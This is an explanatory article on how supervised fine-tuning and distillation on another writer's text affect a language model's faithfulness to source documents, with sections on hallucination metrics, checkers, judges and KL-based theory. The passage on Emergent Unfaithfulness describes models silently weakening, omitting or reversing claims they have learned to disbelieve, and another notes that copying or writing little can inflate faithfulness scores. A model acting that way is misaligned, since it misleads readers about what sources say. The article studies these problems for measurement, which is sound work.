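# Why fine-tuning on another model's text can make a language model less faithful to its source

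## Faithful text, and fine-tuning on another writer's words

People often use language models to summarize a document, translate it or answer questions about it. The output is faithful if the document supports all of it. Developers adapt models to such tasks by fine-tuning, which means further training on a chosen set of examples. The example answers usually come from another writer, such as a journalist, a hired annotator or a larger model. This training can make a model better at its task, and it can also change how closely the model's output follows the document.

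Take an invented news report:

> The port authority closed the Eastgate bridge on 3 November after divers found cracks in two of its piers. Repairs will cost £2.1 million, and the authority expects to reopen the bridge in March.

A faithful summary would be "The Eastgate bridge closed in November because of cracked piers and should reopen in March." If "November" is changed to "October", the sentence is just as fluent, and a reader without the report has no reason to doubt it, but the report does not support it. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same change from November to October to illustrate a corrupted token. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, typically a word or part of a word.

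### Faithful and true

Researchers call unsupported content a hallucination. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document are allowed. They distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. For a document about a bridge that closed in November and reopened in March, "The bridge closed in March" would be intrinsic. "The bridge, built in 1931, closed in November" would be extrinsic, because the construction date is not in the document.

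Faithfulness is agreement with the source, whether or not the source is right, while factuality is agreement with the world. Suppose the reporter got the month wrong and the bridge really closed in October. The October summary is then true but unfaithful, and the November summary is faithful but false. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of model-written summaries for testing hallucination detectors, has a starker example. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is a hallucination, even though it is correct.

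Real data also contains statements that are true but not faithful to their source. Maynez and colleagues show a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's one-sentence summary and one model's output both say it is 2016. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) uses the term "factual hallucinations" for content that is correct but not entailed by the source.

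Maynez and colleagues think extrinsic hallucinations, which are additions from outside the source document, are acceptable in a summary when they are correct and the background knowledge makes it richer, though they note that the field has no consensus. But when their human annotators checked the output of four summarisation systems, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Those systems date from 2020 or earlier, so the share may well differ for current models.

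Papers also differ in how they use the word "factuality". The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that some authors treat the source itself as the "fact", so their "factuality" means the same as faithfulness. For example, Huang and colleagues' "factuality" score compares a summary with its input document. Readers therefore have to check what each score compares the text with.

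### How a model writes, and what fine-tuning changes

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the input and the output so far. The output so far is the prefix. The system picks a token, adds it to the prefix and repeats the step. Researchers have borrowed the word policy from reinforcement learning for this rule, and they write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The probability of a whole output $y$ for an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

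$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the output, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before it. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning terms, calling the input and prefix together a state and the next token an action.

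In the bridge example, $x$ is the report, the prefix is "The Eastgate bridge closed in", and faithfulness at that point depends on how much probability the model gives to "November". If the model writes "October" instead, every later token depends on that mistake, and the model may then say the closure lasted five months where the report implies four.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes an input and a target text $y^{*}$ and changes the weights so that each target token becomes more probable. It does this by minimising

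$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^{*}_t \mid x, y^{*}_{<t})$$

Two features of this formula matter for faithfulness. First, it has no term for whether the document supports a token, so a date that a journalist added from memory counts as much as one copied from the article. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026), which covers the case where another model wrote the target, describes this as uniform, positive credit for every token. Second, the prefix always comes from the target text. In training, the model continues someone else's correct text, but in use it has to continue its own output, a mismatch known as exposure bias.

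Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses to the same input, a preferred one $y^{+}$ and a rejected one $y^{-}$. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, normally a copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ scales the comparison. With the November summary as $y^{+}$ and the October summary as $y^{-}$, the loss falls as the model comes to favour November over October more than the reference model did. Only the difference counts. The loss can fall because the preferred summary gains probability or because the rejected one loses it.

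SFT and DPO can both update every weight in the model, but many experiments use a cheaper method called LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small addition to it, so that the layer computes with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $A$ has only $r$ rows, $B$ has only $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Huang and colleagues set $r = 4$ for every method they compare. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $A$ and $B$ then hold 32,768 numbers between them, against almost 16.8 million in $W$. LoRA restricts how the weights can move. It has no bearing on whose text the model is learning to reproduce.

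### Whose text it is

Zhao and colleagues classify training methods by where the text comes from. On-policy data is text sampled from the current state of the model being trained, and all other text is off-policy. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) count even text from an earlier version of the same model as off-policy, because training has changed the model since the text was sampled.

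Off-model data, a narrower term than off-policy data, is text that a different model wrote. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, prefer the narrower term because "off-policy" can also cover text that the trained model wrote itself. They had GPT-4.1 draft answers and had Qwen3.5-4B, the model they were about to train, rewrite them. The rewrites are off-policy by the usual definition, since Qwen would not have produced them unprompted, but they are not off-model, and training on them lowered Qwen's score on a science exam less than training on GPT-4.1's own rewrites did. The LessWrong post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities* describes another case, in which researchers told models to talk like pirates and then trained each model on its own pirate answers under a normal prompt. Those answers are also off-policy without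 being off-model.

For a model that is learning to summarise, the categories work out as follows.

| Training text | Off-policy? | Off-model? |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries the model samples now, under its ordinary prompt | No | No |
| Summaries from an older checkpoint (a saved earlier version of the model) | Yes | No |
| The model's own summaries under a special prompt | Yes | No |
| Reference summaries by journalists | Yes | No, a person wrote them |
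| Summaries from a stronger model | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary SFT is off-policy, because its target texts exist before training starts and the model being trained contributes nothing to them. Another model often writes them. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that carry out research tasks, lists "strong-to-weak distillation" as one of two main ways to build SFT data. A powerful model such as GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3.1 (the teacher) solves the tasks, and a smaller model (the student) learns from the solutions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, treat SFT on a teacher's text as off-policy distillation from sampled tokens. DPO in its common form is also off-policy, because its pairs come from a fixed collection.

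SFT would be on-policy if it drew fresh samples from the model at every step and trained on all of them. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that the updates would then average out to zero, leaving only the random effect of which samples were drawn. SFT therefore needs training text that differs from what the model already produces, whether because a different author wrote it or because only the good samples were kept.

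The term "off-policy" describes where text came from, not how training on it affects a model. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) used SFT to train a small model (Qwen3-0.6B-Base) on school mathematics in two runs, both off-policy. A mild run raised its accuracy on the mathematics test from 44.8% to 51.2% and left its scores on two unrelated tests almost unchanged. A deliberately harsh run, with five passes over the data and a high learning rate, lowered the mathematics score to 42.0% and a general-knowledge score from 43.6% to 36.4%. These results come from a single small model, and none of the tests measures faithfulness to a document, but they are reason enough not to assume that training is harmful just because it is off-policy.

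### Two shifts with one name

The phrase "distribution shift" is common in this literature and has two meanings. In *SRFT* (2025), a method that combines SFT with reinforcement learning, it means the policy gap, the difference between the policy that produced the demonstrations and the policy of the model in training. Huang and colleagues use it to mean input shift, a change in the documents, since they train on one dataset and test on 11 others. Tests under input shift are called out-of-distribution.

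*Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures the policy gap by computing the log-probability that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to different solutions to mathematics problems. Values closer to zero mean the model is more likely to produce the text. On problems the model could solve unaided, expert solutions averaged −184 and the model's own correct solutions averaged −83. On harder problems, the model was shown the expert solution and asked to solve the problem again in its own way. These retold solutions averaged −259, compared with −281 for the expert solutions, a much smaller difference. The figures appear to be totals over whole solutions. If so, longer solutions score lower because of their length alone, which may explain some of the difference.

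Either shift can occur alone. A model fine-tuned on a stronger model's news summaries and then used to summarise more news has a policy gap but no input shift. If it is instead fine-tuned on its own current news summaries and then is given hospital discharge notes, it has input shift but no policy gap. In practice, the two commonly occur together, because the model is fine-tuned on another author's text about one kind of document and then used on another kind.

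There is a fairly simple reason to expect the two to interact. Suppose the journalists who wrote a set of reference summaries often added the year of an event, as in the Goldsmith example. SFT trains the model to add it too. For well-known news events, the model may often know the right year from its earlier training, so the habit does little damage. But the same weights process every input, and nothing in the training confines the habit to news. Given a discharge note with no year, the model may add one anyway, without the background knowledge to get it right, and whatever it writes next will build on that year. The starting model might have left the year out. The training included no documents like this one, so it would not have corrected the mistake.

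By the same reasoning, fine-tuning could make the model more faithful than it was, if the other author stuck closely to the source and the model carries that habit over to new documents. Experiments are needed to find out which happens, and they are awkward to design. If a test changes both the author of the training text and the kind of document, the two effects can't be separated. Isolating the policy gap requires keeping the documents the same and changing only who wrote the answers.

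Huang and colleagues say their training method avoids "the pitfalls that come with directly training the model to generate off-policy tokens". For a model that works from documents, the question is how training on another writer's text affects its faithfulness to new documents, and why.

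## How faithfulness to a source is measured

Researchers test whether fine-tuning has changed a model's faithfulness by giving it the same documents before and after training and scoring what it writes. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so most experiments use another model as a checker. The result then depends on how often the checker is right and whether it makes the same mistakes on both sets of outputs.

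### Human annotation

An annotator gets a document and a summary, marks each span of the summary that the document does not support, and usually labels the kind of error. For *FaithBench*, eleven people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, did this for 750 summaries that ten language models had written of 75 passages. They labelled a span "unwanted" if it was plainly a hallucination, "benign" if the document did not support it but a reader would accept it, and "questionable" if people could reasonably disagree. The overall label for each summary was the worst label given to any of its spans.

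Even specialists disagree about whether a text is faithful to its source. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators reached 0.749 when choosing between "consistent" and "unwanted". Agreement fell to 0.679 when "benign" was a third option, and to 0.582 when the third option was "questionable" instead. The annotators needed a second round to discuss their differences because agreement in the first was sometimes as low as zero.

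*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine earlier annotation projects into a benchmark called AggreFact. All nine cover summaries of news articles from two collections. Summaries in CNN/DM (CNN and the Daily Mail) stay close to the article's wording, while those in XSum (the BBC) reword it heavily. The projects include FactCC, SummEval, Polytope, FRANK, CLIFF and XSumFaith, the set that Maynez and colleagues annotated.

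| Dataset | Annotators | Unit they labelled | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 2 authors | Summary | – |
| Wang'20 | 3 crowd workers | Sentence | 0.34 (XSum), 0.51 (CNN/DM) |
| SummEval | 5 crowd workers, 3 authors | Summary, on a 5-point scale | 0.70 |
| Polytope | 3 trained annotators | Span | – |
| Cao'22 | 2 authors, 3 graduate students | Named entity | 0.81 |
| XSumFaith | 3 trained annotators | Span | 0.80 |
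| FRANK | 3 crowd workers | Sentence | 0.53 |
| Goyal'21 | 2 authors | Span | – |
| CLIFF | 2 experts | Word | 0.35 (XSum), 0.45 (CNN/DM) |

Kappa, like the earlier scale, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A dash means there is no figure. Tang and colleagues reduced all these schemes to one label per summary, consistent or inconsistent. When they removed duplicates, they found 100 summaries that two projects had labelled differently, 98 of them in both FRANK and XSumFaith. They settled these cases themselves, so the ground truth used to test checkers depends partly on judgement.

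### Automatic checkers

Researchers usually measure how well a checker agrees with human labels by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported texts it passes and the share of unsupported texts it flags. If 90 of 100 summaries are faithful, a checker that passes all 100 has a plain accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing.

The oldest approach still in use uses models trained for textual entailment. Such a model takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To measure faithfulness, the document is used as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and the summary counts as unsupported if the document contradicts it or neither entails nor contradicts it. *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*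 (Jia, Ren and colleagues, 2023) lists results on six annotated datasets. A plain entailment model given the whole document reached between 57.5% and 66.6% balanced accuracy, and SummaC-ZS, a more refined entailment method, reached between 58.4% and 83.8%.

Jia and colleagues' own method needs no entailment training. They reason that a document should make a faithful summary of it more probable. One part of their score is the average rise in token probability when a language model has the document $x$ in its input:

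$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - p(y_i \mid y_{<i})\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the summary. The full score uses logarithms, gives tokens different weights and adds two similar comparisons. It reached 84.4% on SummEval but only 58.9% on XSumFaith.

*MiniCheck* (2024) instead trains a small model to check whether a document supports a sentence. The model takes the document and one sentence and outputs a score from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 counts as "supported". If the sentence contains several facts, the document has to support all of them. For example, "The Eastgate bridge closed in November because of cracked piers" gives an event, a month and a cause.

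The training data requires the model to check each fact in a claim. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then writes a document that supports the claim by including all these sentences, and a second document that fails to support it because one sentence is left out. Another method starts from real documents and deletes their sentences one at a time to see which facts lose support. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the best model also trained on 21,000 from an existing entailment collection.

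The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten human-labelled datasets, to test MiniCheck. Two of the datasets are the halves of AggreFact, and the others include summaries of dialogue, answers to search queries and Wikipedia claims. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the whole test set cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. The same base model scored only 61.4% when trained on the entailment collection without the extra data.

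Scores on individual datasets range widely, from 86.2% on one to 59.0% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. GPT-4 scored only 59.2% on ExpertQA, so the low scores are probably due to the texts or the labels rather than the size of the checker.

Huang and colleagues' summarisation scores come from a larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Examples on Ollama, a site that distributes models, show that it takes a document and a claim and answers Yes or No. Its developer, Bespoke Labs, claims in *Bespoke MiniCheck* that it scores 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact. Huang and colleagues say their 11 test datasets come from AggreFact, which has only nine. They probably mean LLM-AggreFact, which has had 11 since its maintainers added one for *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

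### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can do the same job if the prompt gives it the document, the text to check and a question to answer with a verdict or a rating. Its accuracy depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. On CNN/DM summaries from the newest systems in AggreFact, Tang and colleagues found that ChatGPT reached 66.2% balanced accuracy when asked for a direct yes or no, 49.7% when asked to reason first, and 48.0% when asked to rate the summary from 0 to 100.

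*FaithBench* tested checkers on summaries by more recent models. GPT-4o reached 56.2% with a simple prompt and 52.2% with the step-by-step prompt from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark. The best checker of any kind reached 62.3%, and the three MiniCheck models scored between 50.1% and 55.2%. But the project deliberately chose hard cases, mostly summaries on which five popular checkers, including GPT-4o, disagreed. Those five are bound to do badly on such a set, and the figures give little idea of how often a checker errs on ordinary summaries.

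On the same benchmark, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports much higher accuracy with a judging method called FaithJudge. GPT-4o reached 79.5%, and o3-mini reached 84.0% at its high reasoning setting. If both papers group the human labels in the same way, FaithJudge raised GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 20 points without any change to the model. A judge's reliability therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, so a study that names only the model doesn't give readers enough information to assess its judge.

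A checker that is unreliable on single summaries may still rank models reasonably well, because some of its errors cancel out over many summaries. Vectara's public Hallucination Leaderboard uses an automatic detector to rank dozens of models. Vectara's detectors scored between 49% and 55% on *FaithBench*'s hard cases, but the leaderboard ranked the ten models in *FaithBench* in largely the same order as the human annotators did. Such a ranking is reliable only if the checker's errors affect every model about equally.

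FACTS Grounding tests long answers to requests about a document, and uses several judges to reduce the effect of any one judge's bias. As *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes, the judges first disqualify answers that do not fulfil the request, then pass a remaining answer only if the document supports all of it. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the first version had 1,719 examples and three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and the early leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%.

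The second version uses new judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports the top grounding score as 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and GPT-5.1 only 50.0%. Because the judges changed, the drop from 83.6% to 74.2% does not show that the models got worse.

### Translation metrics

For translation, researchers mostly use learned metrics, which are models that estimate a translation's quality. The metrics take the translation along with its source sentence, a human reference translation or both, and usually give one number per sentence. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) introduced XCOMET, a metric that also marks the spans it classes as errors and gives their categories. The paper reports that XCOMET achieves state-of-the-art results and can largely identify hallucinations and serious local errors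 in stress tests. Huang and colleagues use its sentence score for their translation experiments.

That score measures overall quality, so a clumsy but faithful translation can lose points, and a fluent one with a wrong detail may lose too few. For *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) had professional translators annotate 3,415 German-to-English machine translations. COMET-QE, an earlier metric in the same family as XCOMET, works without a reference translation. It did well on ordinary errors but found fewer than half as many hallucinations as COMET, which uses a reference. The translation model's average log-probability for its own output did about as well as COMET. XCOMET is newer and its developers designed it with such errors in mind, so the result doesn't directly apply to it, but a metric that rates overall quality well may still miss hallucinations.

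### Scoring sentences or whole summaries

A summary with several sentences needs a rule for combining them. Take a five-sentence summary of the report about the Eastgate bridge, with invented scores from a checker that works well:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| The port authority has closed the Eastgate bridge. | 0.98 |
| The closure began in October. | 0.04 |
| Divers had found cracks in two piers. | 0.97 |
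| Repairs will cost £2.1 million. | 0.99 |
| The bridge should reopen in March. | 0.95 |

The report gives the month as November, so the second sentence contradicts it. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results gives the summary 0.79. Scored as a whole, the summary is a single claim with one unsupported part, so a good checker should give it a score near 0. The average roughly measures how much of the summary the report supports, while the whole-summary score measures whether the report supports all of it. Adding five more correct sentences would raise the average to about 0.88, even if the month were still wrong.

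Human labels also come in both forms. *FaithBench* labels a summary by its worst span, whereas some of the ratings that Jia and colleagues use are averages over sentences.

Huang and colleagues use the average in their main results, and they compared the two methods on 300 summaries. Sentence-level scores were slightly higher in most cases, which they attribute to correct sentences raising the average. The Spearman correlation, which compares how the methods rank the summaries, was 0.79, so the rankings were mostly similar, with quite a few exceptions. Both sets of scores came from Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, so the correlation doesn't show which method agrees better with human judgments.

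A summary can be checked whole or in parts, and there are arguments for each. A long summary gives a checker more chances to miss a small error, and on *FaithBench* the two tools that split a summary into parts did better than most that checked it whole. But a sentence such as "It began in October" is hard to check alone because it is unclear what "it" refers to. *MiniCheck* had GPT-4 rewrite such sentences to stand alone, which changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but did not improve accuracy. Splitting sentences further into single facts did not reliably help either.

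### What a high score can hide

The easiest way for a model to get a high faithfulness score is to write little or to copy. The summary "The port authority has closed the Eastgate bridge" is perfectly faithful but leaves out nearly everything a reader would want. Copying the report's first sentence would score just as well. Fine-tuning can change both how much a model writes and how much it copies. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Gemma-3-4B's summaries grew from about 3.5 sentences to 4.5 after SFT, which gave the model more chances to make errors.

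Copying also affects how well a checker works. Jia and colleagues list correlations between human faithfulness ratings and ROUGE-2, which here counts the word pairs a summary shares with its document. The correlations were 0.33 and 0.48 on two sets of CNN/DM summaries, but only 0.01 and 0.11 on two sets of XSum summaries, which reword much more. Modern checkers are less crude, but Tang and colleagues found that every metric they examined needed a lower pass mark for XSum than for CNN/DM. They explain that XSum summaries contain more errors and are harder to verify, so even the faithful ones get lower scores. Learning to copy more can therefore raise a model's score, and learning to paraphrase can lower it, even if the model's faithfulness hasn't changed. Experimenters can guard against this by reporting how much each model copies and comparing outputs with similar amounts of copying.

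A checker may also work best on text like its own training data. Jia and colleagues report results for a checker that came with the FactCC dataset and was trained on artificial errors. Its balanced accuracy was 75.9% on FactCC and between 57.6% and 63.1% on the other five datasets. A likely reason, according to *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021), is that simple artificial errors do not resemble the ones that models make on XSum. Accuracy also depends on which system wrote the summary. Tang and colleagues found that on CNN/DM, metrics' balanced accuracy was about ten points lower on average for summaries from the newest systems than for those from the oldest. One metric fell from 80.3% to 61.6%. On XSum the pattern was mixed.

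These comparisons change both the style and the kind of error, so they don't prove that checkers favour a familiar style. *MiniCheck*'s training data offers some protection against such a bias, because it pairs the same claim with documents that support it and documents that don't, so the claim's wording alone doesn't show whether it is supported. But GPT-4 wrote much of that data, so the checker may still favour text similar to GPT-4's.

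For the effect of training on another writer's text, this is a serious problem. SFT on GPT-4's summaries makes a model write more like GPT-4, and SFT on journalists' summaries makes it write more like a journalist. Suppose a fraction $u$ of a model's sentences is unsupported, and the checker passes a fraction $s$ of the supported sentences and $f$ of the unsupported ones. The expected share of sentences that pass is

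$$(1-u)\,s + u f$$

Suppose 10% of each of two models' sentences are unsupported, and the checker passes 30% of those for either model. If it passes 95% of the supported sentences in one model's style and 88% in the other's, the models score 0.885 and 0.822. They are equally faithful, but their scores differ by 0.063, about three times the gap between Huang and colleagues' method and SFT on Qwen3-8B. Averaging over more summaries won't remove the difference. To correct for it, an experimenter would have to get people to label a sample from each model, without knowing which model wrote it, and estimate the checker's two pass rates, $s$ and $f$, separately for each model.

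### Content that goes missing

A checker tests whether the document supports the summary, not whether the summary includes what matters in the document, so it doesn't penalize omissions. When Tang and colleagues converted Polytope for AggreFact, they labeled summaries as consistent if their only faults were omissions, additions or duplications. In their 2022 translation study, Guerreiro and colleagues also separate incomplete translations from hallucinations. Both choices make sense for detecting invented content, but they let a model omit whatever it has learned to avoid without the omission counting as an inconsistency or a hallucination.

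*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies models that silently change or suppress claims they have learned to treat as false or harmful. Suppose a document states that a study confirmed a disputed treatment works. If a summary omits the finding, a standard checker would pass it. If the summary weakens "confirmed" to "claims", many checkers would probably pass that too. If it states that the treatment failed, a good checker should flag the contradiction. But even that error goes undetected if no test document provokes it, and the paper argues that existing faithfulness benchmarks use only benign sources.

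To address this, they write pairs of documents that differ only in whether the central claim agrees with what the model believes, and compare how faithful the model's summaries are to each. They call the difference the FaithGap. A language model sorts each summary into one of eight kinds of behaviour, including hedging, refusal and silent reversal. They report a kappa of 0.952 for its judgements of whether a summary is faithful, far above the agreement in most of AggreFact's datasets. Their task is probably easier, since each document is built around one known claim.

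For ordinary documents, finding omissions requires a list of what the output should contain. Cheng and colleagues do this for questions about images. Annotators list the essential facts for each question, and a judge decides separately whether an answer covers them and whether it contradicts anything. The two scores can rank models differently. GPT-5 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on avoiding contradictions (64.7% of answers against 58.8%) but lower on covering the essential facts (59.9% against 67.7%). The judge also agreed with people less well on coverage, with an F1 score of 72.3 out of 100, than on contradictions, with 78.2. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms.

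## Theory: what training on another model's tokens does to a model's output

It follows from the loss that SFT changes a model most where the target is a token the model was unlikely to write. Whether this change makes the model less faithful is harder to derive. Researchers have several explanations of how it could, with different predictions about where the errors should appear and whether a better teacher would help.

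### The update at one token

For each possible next token $v$, a model computes a number $z_v$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The SFT loss at one position is $-\log p_{y^{*}}$, where $y^{*}$ is the target token. Its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} p_v - 1 & \text{if } v = y^{*} \\ p_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

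Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative. The target's logit rises in proportion to $1 - p_{y^{*}}$, and every other logit falls in proportion to that token's own probability. Take the Eastgate bridge again, with invented probabilities for the token after "The Eastgate bridge closed in":

| Token | Probability | Derivative if the target is "November" | Derivative if the target is "October" |
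|---|---|---|---|
| November | 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.90 |
| early | 0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| October | 0.01 | +0.01 | −0.99 |
| All others together | 0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

Training on the correct month barely changes the model, because the model already gave that month a high probability. Training on the wrong month changes the logits about ten times as much (the absolute changes sum to 1.98, compared with 0.20).

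A harmless difference in wording can have just as large an effect. If the teacher wrote "closed on 3 November" and the model gave "on" a probability of 0.01, the derivative for "on" would also be −0.99. If the model wrongly favoured October and gave November 0.01, the useful correction towards November would be equally strong. The derivative depends only on how improbable the token was. Because the model uses the same weights for every document, the update also shifts its logits on other documents, by amounts that the formula does not give.

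Text by another writer tends to contain more tokens that the model gives low probability than the model's own text does. Zhao and colleagues found this in *Mind the Gap* for expert solutions to mathematics problems. If it is large updates that damage a model, training on another writer's text should do more damage than training on the model's own, even when that text is entirely faithful to its source.

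### Forward and reverse KL

When the training text comes from a teacher model, SFT pushes the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's. Suppose that at some position the teacher writes token $v$ with probability $q_v$ and the student gives it probability $p_v$. Averaged over many samples from the teacher, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is $p_v - q_v$, which is zero only when the two probabilities are equal.

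The same holds for whole texts. KL divergence measures how far a distribution $P$ lies from another distribution $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Averaged over the teacher's samples, the SFT loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_{\text{teach}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{teach}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + H(\pi_{\text{teach}})$$

where $H(\pi_{\text{teach}})$ is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. The entropy does not depend on the student's weights, so training cannot change it and in effect minimises only the KL term. Researchers call this term the forward KL. Liu and colleagues give the derivation token by token in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*. A dataset with one teacher summary per document gives a noisy estimate of the forward KL, because it contains one of the many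 summaries the teacher could have written.

On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL instead. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its probability for each token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teach}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teach}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

This requires a teacher that can score any text the student writes, which a file of journalists' summaries cannot do.

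The forward KL is large when the student rarely writes something the teacher often writes, and the reverse KL is large when the student often writes something the teacher rarely writes. Both are zero if the student matches the teacher exactly. If it can't, each may be lowest for a different student. In the invented example below, the teacher opens a summary with either the bridge's closure or the repairs, and almost never with an unsupported claim. Suppose the student is too small to match the teacher, and training can produce only student A or student B.

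| | Closure | Repairs | Unsupported claim | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Student A | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student B | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Student A uses both openings and makes unsupported claims 30% of the time. It has the lower forward KL, because student B has almost stopped using an opening the teacher uses in half of its summaries. Student B has the lower reverse KL, because it rarely writes anything the teacher would not. In general, forward KL encourages the student to cover the teacher's full range of responses, while reverse KL lets a limited student concentrate on those it can represent (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026, *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*). But if student A made unsupported claims 20% of the time instead of 30%, its reverse KL would be 0.43 and it would have the lower divergence on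 both measures.

Comparing SFT with on-policy distillation therefore changes both which model generates the text and the direction of the divergence, but the two can be varied separately. Liu, Wei and Zimmert prove that a learner can minimise reverse KL using the teacher's text, and reach the same optimal rate as with the student's text, if the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens are available at each position. If only the teacher's probability for the generated token is available, learning from the student's text can take many more examples, since the student may never generate the tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. Their proofs bound how often the teacher can assign very low probability to the student's text, and these bounds may grow with the text's length.

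### Correcting for the policy gap

Reinforcement learning has a standard correction for training on text that another policy wrote, called importance sampling. Each text gets a weight

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the training text. A summary that the model would write twice as often as the journalist counts double, and one that it would write a tenth as often counts a tenth. With these weights, an average over the journalist's summaries estimates the average over the model's own.

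Provided the journalist could have written anything the model could, the weights average 1 however large the policy gap is, but their variance grows with it:

$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \sum_y \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)} - 1$$

Suppose a summary has 100 tokens, each an independent choice between two words, and the model picks each word half the time. If the journalist picks the first word 60% of the time, the variance of the weights is about 58. If the journalist picks it 80% of the time, the variance is about $2.4\times10^{19}$. A typical summary then has a weight of roughly four billionths, and since the average is still 1, nearly all the weight falls on summaries so rare that no dataset would contain them. The differences at each token multiply, so the problem gets much worse as texts get longer.

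Zhao and colleagues use a common approximation to the exact correction. They weight each token separately and set the denominator to 1, so the weight is the model's own probability $p$ for the target token. No weight can then exceed 1, and there is no need to know how likely the journalist was to choose a word. The size of the update to the target's logit becomes $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p = 0.5$. For the wrong month in the bridge example, where $p = 0.01$, it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. A confidently wrong model would also hardly learn from a correction, because it gives the right token a low probability.

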